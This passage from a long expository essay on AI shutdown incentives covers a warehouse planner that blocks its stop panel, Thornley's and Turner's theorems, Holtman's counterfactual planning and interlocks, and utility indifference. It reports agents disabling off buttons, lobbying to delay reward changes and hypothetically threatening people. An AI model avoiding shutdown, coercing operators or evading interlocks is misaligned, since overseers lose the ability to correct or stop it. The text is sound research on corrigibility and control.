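  :precondition (and (ready) (holding crate1)
                     (robot-at cell-b) (free cell-b))
  :effect (and (parked crate1) (not (holding crate1))
               (not (free cell-b))
               (probabilistic 0.1 (not (ready)))))
```

People, panels and switches do not appear in the file or the modeller's notes. In reality the robots stopped because operators pressed the emergency stop, which they can reach only when cell A is clear. If other faults still spoil 5% of the remaining runs, parking in cell A has a 95% chance of success and parking in cell B 85.5%, the same figures as for a planner whose model includes the panel. A planner that maximises success therefore blocks the panel. This time the crate is in front of the panel because the planner chose cell A to lower the probability of being disabled, not by accident.

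The invariance proof still holds, because moving the panel would not change the file. But step 3 is doubtful, because the planner is now choosing a plan for its effect on what is in fact the off switch. The first file cannot be made safe by having a term for being ready but none for the switch, because renaming `ready` to `nobody-has-pressed-stop` would not change any plan.

Thornley's first theorem applies to this planner, although it did not apply to the original crate planner. Parking in cell B corresponds to leaving the button alone, with a 10% chance of a stop, and parking in cell A corresponds to preventing a press, with no chance of a stop. (The file has no action for causing a press, but the comparison between the other two does not depend on one.) The theorem requires the agent to meet six conditions, including that its preferences are not circular and that it thinks at least one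 step ahead. A planner that maximises the probability of success meets all six, and it prefers not to be disabled because a disabled robot cannot finish the task. The proof applies whether the stop comes from a button or a person.

Thornley also proves that patient agents will accept a loss to avoid being stopped. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 if that prevents a shutdown before tomorrow's discoveries. Planners make the same trade in Triangle Tireworld, a standard benchmark about a car on a triangular road network. Each move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) explains that a car with a flat tyre and no spare has no available actions, so it can never reach the goal. According to *Action Schema Networks* (2017), the most reliable route is also the longest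 because the spare tyres lie along the outside edge. Tolpin's *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses a version in which reaching the goal earns 10 points, getting stuck loses 10 and each step loses 0.1. The difference between reaching the goal and getting stuck is 20 points, so an extra step is worth taking if it cuts the probability of getting stuck by more than half a percentage point.

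*Action Schema Networks* also describes a benchmark about a pizza delivery driver who passes a toll booth. If the driver does not pay, there is a 50% chance that the angry attendant will drop the barrier on the car on the way back and crush it. By paying, the driver avoids being disabled by a person, although the planner's model does not need to represent the attendant as a person.

Among planners that maximise, this tendency extends beyond a few unlucky examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that task models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can end up in any of three terminal states, one of which is shutdown, and that their rewards are 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids it in the other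 four. With more terminal states, shutdown has the highest reward in a smaller share of the orders. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where the terminal state is "game over" and the model contains no operators. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite models, and the paper cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal.

Thorstad objects that such counts depend on how the modeller chooses the states. The modeller could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the model, so the same counting argument now favours entering it, even though an agent there is effectively switched off. To recognise a term that plays the role of shutdown, a modeller therefore has to check what the agent can still do afterwards rather than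 count states.

### A test for such terms

A modeller can ask two questions about any fact in the model, or any combination of facts:

1. Once it holds, and the goal has not been reached, has the agent lost every action that could still affect the task?
2. Can the agent's actions change the probability that it comes to hold?

If both answers are yes, the term plays the role of shutdown, whatever its name.

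The first question excludes success, which also ends the run in many models. It also excludes ordinary failures. If the crate falls down a lift shaft, the goal is lost but the robot can still drive around. Dreamland is included, because counting sheep has no effect on the task. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing an agent's "death" in their model in a similar way, by removing all its actions except those that have no effect. A pause needs more care because it removes the robot's actions only temporarily. If it outlasts a deadline for the task, the result is the same as a shutdown.

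For the second question, a modeller can use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely an event is under a given policy. If the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies differ, the agent's actions affect how likely the event is. In the new warehouse file, the probability of being disabled is zero if the robot parks in cell A and 10% if it parks in cell B, so `(not (ready))` meets both conditions. A risk that looks constant can also meet the second condition. If the power has a 1% chance of failing for good at every step, whatever the robot does, a ten-step plan has a 9.6% chance of losing power and a five-step plan only 4.9%. A planner that maximises success will then favour the shorter plan, other things being equal.

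The test also finds harmless terms. A flat tyre with no spare available meets both conditions, and operators usually want a planner to avoid that. The modeller therefore still has to find out what makes such a term true in the real world, which the files cannot show. For example, an empty battery disables a robot, and carrying a spare makes that less likely. But if operators stop the robot by pulling out its battery, the spare will keep it running afterwards.

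A modeller who finds a dangerous term could delete it, but the resulting plans would ignore real breakdowns. The modeller could instead have the planner treat the risk as unaffected by its actions. A threshold goal is a third option, but it works only if the threshold is low enough. A planner required to reach an 85% chance of success can park in either cell, since cell B offers 85.5%, so it doesn't need to block the panel. If somebody raises the requirement to 90%, only cell A meets it.

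## Leaving people out of the model

Premise 2 also rules out terms for the operators. In the crate task this took no effort, because the modeller never wrote a predicate for a person. Several researchers have proposed something similar for much more capable systems, which would understand matter and technology but not minds. Such systems would probably learn their models from data, so their developers would have to stop them from forming a model of people, which is much harder than not supplying one.

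### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a genie that can model minds only with an approved class of models. One approved model might predict that a person standing in an aisle will leave it within a minute. The word "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour without discussing what happens inside the head.

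Yudkowsky hopes this restriction would help with four problems. An AI that understood its programmers well could deceive or manipulate them. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. An AI that understood AI minds, including its own, might find it easier to redesign itself to be more capable. Such an AI might also model a distant, hostile superintelligence and come under its influence by doing so. An AI restricted in this way could still be extremely good at engineering, which Yudkowsky considers enough for some world-changing achievements.

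Most of the theoretical problems in building a safe genie would remain unsolved, including how to make it accept correction. The restriction also rules out some obvious ways for an AI to learn what its users want, since those methods require it to understand the users.

Yudkowsky outlines two kinds of design. In one, the genie may modify itself, but an internal check detects when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and passes it to an approved model. The check must detect every attempt to model a person or anything that people partly affect, which includes most of what happens in a city. To rule out mindcrime, the genie also needs a test that certifies that computations are not persons. The test must have no loopholes but still pass enough ordinary computations for the genie to work. The genie must also keep all these safeguards when it rewrites itself.

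In the other design, the AI does not improve itself, and its programmers know every algorithm it uses and what each one can model. Human monitors approve each new subject, so they can refuse to let the AI study how to manipulate programmers. The Arbital entry warns that this takes a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tries to open a new subject involving people every second and somebody has to check each one by hand. This design is closer to a planner with a supplied model, where a person chooses the whole vocabulary in advance.

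### Why a model of people adds risk

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for caution about powerful systems that model people. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Engineers test it on data from imaginary cities, and the designs look good. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that merely impress the engineers.

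Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. A second AI also produces good designs half the time, and reviewers still approve 90% of them, but it knows the reviewers so well that they also approve 80% of its bad designs. The probability that an approved design from this AI is good is only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

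Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving people out does not remove the problem entirely. If engineers keep modifying an AI until they can see no flaws in its designs, they will tend to end up with designs whose flaws they cannot see. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, whereas an AI with a model of the reviewers can select for approval throughout its search.

Bugs are also more dangerous in a system that knows about people. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, an AI meant to solve puzzles will do badly at them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences may pursue what people most dislike. A faulty AI that understands psychology well can hide its activity better. If an AI cares about the things people value, outsiders can manipulate it by threatening those things. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention mindcrime. Another risk they raise is that a system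 built to predict people, who are agents, might develop an agent-like part with its own goals, though they think this risk is only slightly higher in systems that model people.

They write that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models to manipulate people. This is plausible for a detailed psychological model but not for a forecast of how many passengers will take the eight o'clock train. Allowing only an approved class of crude models, like Yudkowsky's, would therefore keep much of the safety benefit without banning every fact about people.

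Kumar and Garrabrant concede four difficulties:

- It is not obvious how to put a system that knows nothing of people to good use.
- Even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them.
- Turning a vague request into a precise specification seems to require understanding the person who made it.
- On some tasks, a system that models people may simply perform best.

### STEM AI

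In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turns the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a system purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which help people see what a network is computing, to check that it is not modeling anything beyond those problems.

Hubinger assesses each proposal on two kinds of alignment. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a system that actually pursued what its training rewards. STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment, because the best possible problem-solver would have instrumental subgoals that put it at odds with people. Inner alignment is about what the training produces, and the hope is that a system that never considers anything outside its sandbox will not develop such subgoals. But Hubinger notes that it could still create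 other models that do consider the outside world. Developers would therefore also have to keep it from developing any internal process that searches for ways to achieve an objective, or make sure that any such process judges its outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. Hubinger expects either condition to be easier to enforce when the system does not model people.

The proposal also has to be competitive. In 2020 it was unclear whether machine learning would do as well on hard scientific problems as on language, so Hubinger left open how much training would cost. Confining the finished system to science would greatly limit what it could do, but progress on protein folding or nanotechnology might still be worth more than anything another kind of advanced AI could offer.

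### People inferred from the things they make

Training data that never mentions people can still contain traces of them. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, used molecules from a public database of drug research to train a classifier that predicts from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 authors published it. A correct author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for guesses based only on how often each author appears.

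They then gave these guesses to a second program, together with the identity of a protein, and had it predict whether the molecule would act on the protein. The program scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one given the molecule's structure scored 0.656. Blevins and Quigley conclude that such a program can do well by learning which laboratories work on which proteins. But they could also reconstruct much of a molecule's structure from the guesses about its author, so the second program may have used some chemistry.

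These traces vary in strength. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, predicted the author, journal and year of publication from materials' chemistry, then used only those predictions to estimate the materials' properties. For a class of light-emitting molecules, this method estimated the colour of the light better than a simple baseline, but worse than using the chemistry directly. For battery capacity, it was no better than guessing the average. For solar-cell materials, it judged whether a material was in the top tenth with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.9% using the chemistry, but always answering "no" would also be right about 90% of the time.

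In both chemistry papers the researchers supplied authors' names as labels, so the results show that the information is in the data, but not that a system would extract it without being told to. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a language model that did extract such information, although it was trained only to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. A simple classifier could tell strong players from weak ones from the model's internal activity with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model also used its estimate of skill. When Karvonen shifted its internal activity towards "strong player" in games that began with twenty random moves, its win rate against a weak chess program rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

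Estimating skill helped this language model because it was predicting moves made by people of varying ability. A program that learns chess by playing against itself never encounters such people. Representing roughly how well somebody plays chess is also very different from representing the fact that they can switch off a computer.

The objection is therefore weak for proof search on computer-generated problems and for materials design based on simulations. It is stronger for a system that learns from proofs or papers that people wrote, because their choice of problems and methods reflects their interests. Even then, the system may learn little from those choices about how to deceive anyone.

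### Preventing a system from learning about people

Leaving a subject out of the data may not keep it out of the model, because other facts are connected to it. In a companion entry, *epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is inside your basement. To predict the electricity bill or the smell in the hall, it would probably build something that did the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one. The fact `ready` in the second warehouse file was a stand-in of this kind, and a learning system could derive one from the same logs.

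Language models can also reconstruct facts from scattered hints. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller language models and more complex facts. The Paris result also relied on prior knowledge of the city, which a system never exposed to human text would lack.

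Filtering has worked for narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed about 8–9% of the documents from a language model's training data to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered model did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data, and it resisted relearning the knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text. It could still use such knowledge when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents. Knowledge of people, by contrast, appears in almost everything people write, so a filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little text.

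Developers can also actively suppress a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for a language model with about a billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Bringing it back to the level of an unfiltered model then took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about twenty times as many as after filtering alone, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the text used in the original training. Outside medicine, the model's answers worsened most on biology, the nearest subject, though far less than on medicine. If the unwanted subject were people, the neighbouring subjects would include medicine, economics and history.

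Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a computer-generated virtual environment, which they expect to make it much less likely to form models of people than training it on human text and video. At least one company is pursuing superintelligence in a related way. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion, wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning it is betting against large language models. The contents of the environments still matter, because a system that earns more reward by predicting simulated customers will learn to predict customers.

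A system that knows nothing about people may also learn about them quickly. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defines a "STEM-level" AI as one with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as a human can, and predicts that such systems will be good at other tasks too. If that is right, keeping a STEM AI ignorant of people would also mean controlling the data it receives after training, including what its users tell it. Yudkowsky notes that the exclusion only has to be good enough for its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent manipulation, a STEM AI that can guess who designed a molecule may be acceptable.

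### Foreseeing how people will respond

A system whose model leaves people out may harm them, and it cannot foresee how they will respond to its plans. Suppose a rail line carries 10,000 passengers an hour but has room for only 8,000. A planner adds a second line that takes 3,000 of them, which should leave 7,000 on the first. But the extra space attracts 2,000 people who used to drive, so the first line is overcrowded again.

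The modeller can fix this by supplying a formula for how many drivers switch to the train as crowding falls. This is a crude model of people that Yudkowsky's genie could be allowed to use. It predicts how many people will travel without showing how to talk a safety inspector into approving a bad design. Such formulas work less well when a few people study the plan and react to it, as a rival company or city council might, because predicting their reactions requires some idea of what they know and want.

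The objection is very weak for proof search, because people's reactions cannot make a valid proof invalid. It is nearly as weak for materials design, since a crystal's melting point does not depend on how people react. Bringing a new material into production involves workers, regulators and competitors, but people can plan that part themselves.

### Tasks that need an understanding of people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, doubted that the behaviorist genie would matter, partly because people are unlikely to accept such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. Whether they would accept it depends partly on market pressure. The size of the loss depends on the task. The loss is small for proof search, because a mathematician can state a theorem exactly and a program can check the proof. It is also small for materials design when engineers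 can put their requirements into numbers, such as strength, weight and melting point. It is much larger for teaching, negotiation and management, because these tasks consist mostly of understanding people.

Christiano also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people already has a serious flaw, which will probably cause trouble in some other way. The crate planner supports the claim that the flaw already exists. Its goal never gave any weight to the operators' ability to stop it, so adding the panel and the operators to its model is enough to give it a reason to block the panel. Kumar and Garrabrant would reply that developers will make mistakes anyway, and that the worst consequences of those mistakes depend on the system's knowledge of people. This is a good reason to keep such knowledge from a system that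 doesn't need it, but it isn't a reason to trust the system's goal.

Even a very successful STEM AI would leave people to decide what to do with its results. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that solving theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing does not by itself produce a good future. Hubinger mainly worries that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, cannot help align later systems, since that work involves thinking about people. The technology it produced could make advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. Developers could direct STEM AI towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger thinks it is quite unclear whether this would work.

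## Knowing about the off switch but planning as if it did nothing

A system that learns its own model may find out about its off switch, even if its developers carefully avoid the subject. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman, a systems architect who works on AI safety, describes a planner that can know about the switch without gaining a reason to control it. The planner learns whatever it can about the world, then plans in an altered copy of its model where pressing the switch does not stop it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving, but the method also works for small planners. The design gives up premise 2, because the model now has a term for the switch. It is meant to preserve step 3, that the planner never chooses a plan because of its effect on the switch.

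### The learning world and the planning world

The learning world is the one the agent acts in, which for a real robot is the real world. The agent records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning program turns this record into a function L, which predicts how likely each next state is after a given action. Learning is "reasonable" if L eventually gets close enough to the true probabilities, S, for the purpose at hand, for example by passing a benchmark test.

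The planning world exists only inside the agent's computer. At every step the agent builds a new one that starts at the current state, predicts the results of actions with L, and scores them with a reward function R. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected score in this planning world, then performs that policy's first action in the learning world.

Usually designers want the planning world to be as accurate as L allows, and Holtman calls an agent built this way a factual planner. A counterfactual planner has a planning world that its designers made wrong on purpose. In the simplest example, the planning world ends after N steps, although the agent will act for much longer. This agent never starts a project that would take more than N steps to produce any benefit. Its record and L stay accurate and only the planning world is wrong, so the agent doesn't have to believe that the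 world is about to end.

### Three interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. The main agent in the paper has three:

- a stop button for the operators
- a time limit, in case something prevents the operators from pressing the button
- a power limit, which stops the agent when the expected score of its best plan gets too high.

The power limit is meant for an agent that becomes much more capable than anyone expected. Holtman treats the expected score as a measure of power because it shows how well the agent can achieve its goals, whether through intelligence, resources or anything else. If a factory normally makes a few thousand paperclips and the agent finds a plan for making a billion, the interlock can stop the agent before it starts.

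In the learning world, a variable m is either "go" or "stop". While m is "go", the agent takes the action that is best in the planning world. Any of the three interlocks can set m to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing.

The planning world has no m. It still contains the button, and L may predict quite accurately when people will press it, but the imaginary agent there keeps acting after they do. Nothing happens in the planning world when the time runs out or the expected score passes the limit either, so the planner has no reason to hold back a powerful plan to stay below the limit.

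Holtman distinguishes between two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises R, and nothing there can stop it. The agent in the learning world just copies its actions. Holtman argues that people overlook this distinction when they object that a clever enough agent would notice that the interlocks lower its score and would remove them. A better search would find better plans for the planning world, but it would not put the interlocks back into that world. Similarly, in the invariance proof for the crate planner, more computing power could not make the plan depend on something missing from the files.

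### Two cells with the same value

Suppose the warehouse planner's model now includes the panel and the operators. Operators who can reach the panel stop 10% of runs. As before, a planner with a true model therefore values cell B at only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and cell A at 0.95, so it chooses cell A and blocks the panel.

A counterfactual planner makes the same prediction about the operators. But in its planning world the robot carries on after a press, and those runs also succeed 95% of the time. The value of cell B is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95, the same as cell A's. Being stopped would not itself lower the planner's expected score, so the planner has no direct incentive to block the panel. Thornley's first theorem does not apply, because it is about agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed.

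The counterfactual planner has no reason to keep the panel clear either. The two cells tie, so it may put the crate in front of the panel as a side effect, as the original crate planner did. It differs from a planner with a true model when blocking the panel has a drawback. Suppose the floor in cell A, in front of the panel, is uneven, which lowers the success rate there to 90%. The planner with a true model still chooses cell A, but the counterfactual planner chooses cell B.

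| Success in A and B if nobody presses stop | Planner with a true model | Counterfactual planner |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | A (0.95 against 0.855) | Either (0.95 each) |
| 90% and 95% | A (0.90 against 0.855) | B (0.95 against 0.90) |
| 96% and 95% | A (0.96 against 0.855) | A (0.96 against 0.95) |

In the last row, an advantage of one percentage point is enough for the counterfactual planner to block the panel. Operators who want the panel clear have to add an incentive, such as a penalty for covering it. They can write that penalty because this model has a term for the panel, which the original warehouse files lack.

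Because the robot plans as if nobody could stop it, it also never prepares for a stop. If somebody presses the button while it is carrying a crate through a fire door, it might leave the door jammed open. Holtman suggests that a more advanced agent could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing, and such a routine could include clearing the doorway.

### Finding the switch in a learned model

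In the warehouse, a programmer can edit a file to make pressing stop harmless. In an online exchange with Holtman, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked how this would work in a learned model. Byrnes pictured the model of a future AGI as a huge network of concepts, learned from scratch and constantly revised. If programmers knew which concept meant "I get turned off", they could block every inference through it, or prevent the system from attaching a negative value to it.

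Byrnes did not know how to find that concept reliably. If programmers deleted it, the system could reinvent it, perhaps without ever having seen a shutdown. The system could also have four unconnected concepts of being turned off, and the programmers would have to find all four.

Holtman answered that programmers write the key parts of the planning world by hand. They specify a chain of states, actions and rewards, and the learned function L fills in only what happens inside the states. In the hand-written part, the planner can always take its next action, whatever L predicts about the button. The programmers therefore don't have to find the button inside L, which can be almost unreadable.

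Byrnes also asked whether the learned part might contain a second copy of the switch and its consequences. Holtman expected L to include the button, but not the rule that makes the agent stop when somebody presses it. The agent's record makes this plausible. After a press, the agent's computer issues the action "do nothing" and the crate stays where it is, so L learns that doing nothing leaves crates in place. The record has no case in which the computer issues "move" after a press and the robot fails to move.

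The record has no case of "move" succeeding after a press either, so L has to extrapolate. Holtman describes one way this could go wrong, in which L includes a simulation of the agent's own computer and predicts events from what that computer would do, ignoring the action under consideration. Such an L could fit the record perfectly, because the computer chose every recorded action. Holtman told Byrnes that an agent with this L would freeze up, since no action it considered would make any difference in the planning world. If L made half its predictions this way, stopping would matter again in the planning world, and the agent would have an incentive to prevent a press.

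Holtman considers such errors very unlikely in a good learning system. Learning programs are biased toward simple explanations, and an agent that sometimes acts at random can observe that its motors carry out the action issued, not the one its computer would normally choose. But the agent never acts at random after the off switch is pressed, because it then does nothing, so for those moments the argument depends on the bias toward simple explanations.

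The wiring of the button matters too. The paper counts an agent's motors and sensors as part of its environment. If the emergency stop cuts power to the motors, then the robot's inability to move without power is a fact about the environment, and an accurate L would include it. The planner would then value cell B at 0.855 again. To avoid this, the designers must either make the button act on the agent's computer or write into the planning world that the power stays on.

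Holtman's answer is convincing for a system in which people write the planning procedure and a separate learning program supplies the predictions. Byrnes was thinking of something more like a brain, and later explained that the assumption of learning from scratch came from trying to understand the brain's algorithms. If a system learns how to plan along with everything else, as a language model does, there is no hand-written step where programmers can make the next action always available, so Byrnes's question remains open for that system. The same question affects *Stop button*, a post proposing an AI that reasons about what would happen if people did or did not want to press the button, because the proposal needs a model in which programmers can identify a variable for "human wants to press the button".

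### Hiding the switch

Byrnes asked what Holtman's design offered over building an off switch and not telling the AGI about it. In the crate task, the two methods lead to the same choices. A planner whose model leaves out the panel also values both cells at 0.95 if the model includes the 5% of runs that fail for other reasons.

An ordinary planner kept unaware of its off switch starts to behave differently from a counterfactual planner once it learns about the switch. Holtman expected a reasonably curious agent to learn about the button eventually, so safety would depend on what it did next. An ordinary planner that learns about the panel lowers its estimate for cell B from 0.95 to 0.855 and starts blocking the panel. The counterfactual planner can know about the panel from the first day and still value the cells equally. Its developers can also show it the button to test how it responds,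 which would ruin a design based on secrecy.

However, a classical planner with a supplied model does not seek out new information. The panel enters its model only if somebody changes the files, so hiding the switch can work for as long as people control those files. Hiding the switch also means that nobody has to decide which effects of a press the planner should disregard.

Developers can also let the agent see the button but hide the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot earns reward by staying in a blue cell, and people can press a big red button to take control of it. With an ordinary button, the robot learns during training to walk over, disable the button and return to the blue cell, which earns it 9,945 points, slightly less than the maximum. When people press the modified button and move the robot away, it still perceives itself in the blue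 cell, so it learns to stay in that cell. This works only while the agent is fooled, and a more capable agent in a more complicated world would be harder to fool. Holtman's method does not require the agent to have any false beliefs.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Some common learning algorithms ignore interruptions without being designed to. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor can replace before they take effect. Q-learning, one of these algorithms, estimates how good each action is in each state. It values each new state as if the agent will take the best action there, even if the supervisor is going to replace that action. The paper proves that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

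Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward in practice. They can therefore settle on a policy that disables an off switch, even if no planner ever represents the switch.

A drawback of ignoring interventions is that Q-learning can also fail to learn to avoid damage. A robot may damage its gripper so badly that it can no longer carry out some of its actions. If the damage replaces those actions in the same way a supervisor would, Q-learning ignores it too. Holtman's design is more selective because its planning world leaves out the three interlocks but can still include a broken gripper.

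The proof also depends on how the modeller describes an interruption. In the second warehouse file, being disabled changes the state by making the fact `ready` false. If Q-learning were run with that file as its environment, it would learn that cell B sometimes leads to a state where nothing works, and would choose cell A. Holtman's method could not help either unless the modeller discovered that operators were causing the stops.

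### Paying the agent for being stopped

An older approach, utility indifference, changes the score but not the world. When people stop the agent, it receives the score it would have expected had they let it continue. If each stopped run in the warehouse earns 0.95, cell B is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95, the same as in the counterfactual planning world. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) used this kind of compensation in an agent whose reward function people can replace while it runs. Holtman later found that a counterfactual planner could reproduce that agent's behaviour exactly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple version is fragile. The agent lets people stop it if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but avoids the button if doing so brings a small gain, such as reusable parts. The last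 row of the table above has the same weakness.

The 2020 paper tested compensation in a simulated car factory. A petrol car earns two points and an electric car one, but people are due to change the reward function after the agent's sixth action so that each petrol car loses two points. At every step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. The agent gives up two points by building one fewer petrol car, but gains about ten for each step of delay, because ten petrol cars earn 20 points and ten electric cars earn 10. Without compensation, the agent lobbied, and people never made the change if the lobbying was effective enough. The agent never lobbied with compensation, however effective lobbying would have been.

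Planning as if a press did nothing is different from considering only the runs in which nobody presses. Suppose the crate slips in 5% of runs, and operators who can reach the panel will press "stop" exactly when they see it slipping. Cell B then succeeds in every run that nobody stops, so a planner that considered only those runs would value it at 1. If a press does nothing, the crate still falls in 5% of runs, and the value is 0.95. Holtman attributes the failure of Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 attempt at utility indifference to this kind of confusion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a way to make an agent act as if an event could never happen, but they apply it only to events whose probability the agent cannot change. That excludes a press, which the robot can prevent by parking in cell A.

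### Incentives that come through people

An indirect incentive is a reason to control the switch that arises through something else the agent values or uses. Suppose the operators take the crate away after every press, which spoils the run. In the planning world, the robot can still move after a press, but the operators still take the crate. Cell B is again worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the planner again blocks the panel, even though it places no value on staying switched on.

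Holtman gives the example of an agent that maximizes paperclips and might threaten to kill people unless they help make them. The button cannot stop the agent in the planning world, but if L accurately predicts how real people think, it will predict that threats work better when people can't reach a stop button. Blocking access to the button then becomes the first step of a plan to coerce them. The agent has no incentive to try this if the operators would always reach the button first, but if it has a good chance of blocking them in time, the plan may be the best one available. With luck, the plan's expected score will be so high that the power limit stops the agent before it begins.

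People in the planning world may also behave strangely because their controls don't work. In earlier simulations that Holtman describes, people who could no longer correct an agent through its input terminal physically attacked it. An agent that expects attacks has a reason to prepare for them in the real world. Designers could make the imaginary people stronger so that the agent is less willing to start a fight, but Holtman warns that this could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous.

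A planner whose model has no people in it cannot form any of these plans. Designers could therefore combine the two methods by keeping detailed knowledge of people out of a system and also having it disregard the switch. But even a crude model, in which somebody removes the crate after a press, is enough to produce the 0.855.

### Errors, accidents and second agents

Because the switch is also a physical object, an agent whose plans don't depend on whether it works may still take it apart for scrap metal or spare parts. The input terminal faces the same danger, so Holtman suggests placing it far from the factory and giving the agent an easier-to-get supply of the same materials nearby. The agent then has no reason to go to the terminal.

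Learning errors can bring back a direct incentive. Holtman gave Byrnes the example of an L that wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory. The agent would then try hard to prevent a press. Holtman therefore recommended starting with a system that already predicts its environment well. An agent that tries random actions to learn could also break an interlock by accident. The paper says that designers can reduce these risks but cannot prove they are zero, so a powerful agent should have several independent safety mechanisms.

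Holtman has since called the technical problem of making AI systems correctable mostly solved, even for AGI, and considers it harder to get companies to use the solutions. Holtman also concedes that people can only speculate about AGI until one exists. The 2021 paper leaves one large technical problem open. An agent might build a second agent to help with its task, and would have no reason to give it the interlocks. Unless the power limit triggers early enough to stop the first agent before it finishes the second, the second keeps running after the first stops.

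## What a plan represents and what carrying it out causes

An agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing may still dismantle the switch for spare parts, and a planner whose files do not include the switch may still direct a robot that blocks it. Both designs control a planner's reasons for choosing a plan, but the plan's effect on the switch also depends on the building, the robot and the people nearby.

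### Two kinds of confinement

Let X be something in the real world, such as whether operators can reach the stop panel. A planner is representationally confined with respect to X if its plan depends only on the supplied model and the goal, and nothing in that model stands for X. A term can stand for X whatever its name, as `ready` did in the second warehouse file.

Causal confinement concerns what happens when the robot carries out the plan. With ε again standing for the chance factors in a situation, write X_π(ε) for the value X takes if the robot carries out plan π, and X₀(ε) for the value it takes if the robot stays at the dock. The planner is causally confined with respect to X if

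X_π(ε) = X₀(ε)

for every plan π it could return and every situation ε. Neither property implies the other, as four versions of the warehouse show.

| Warehouse | Representational confinement | Causal confinement |
|---|---|---|
| The files omit the panel, which is on a wall that no crate can block | Holds | Holds |
| The files omit the panel, and a crate in cell A blocks it | Holds | Fails |
| The files include a stop button, which operators wear on their belts | Fails | Holds |
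| The files include the panel, and a crate in cell A blocks it | Fails | Fails |

The second warehouse is the original one. In the third, the planner's model may correctly predict that operators will press the button in 10% of runs. But they can press it wherever the crate goes, so both cells are worth 0.855 and the planner gains nothing from knowing about the button.

A person can establish what a model represents by reading the files, but establishing causal confinement requires surveying the building, and it can stop holding overnight if an electrician moves the panel. Causal confinement must also be defined relative to particular things the plan leaves unchanged, because a plan that left everything unchanged would not park the crate.

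### How a goal comes to leave something out

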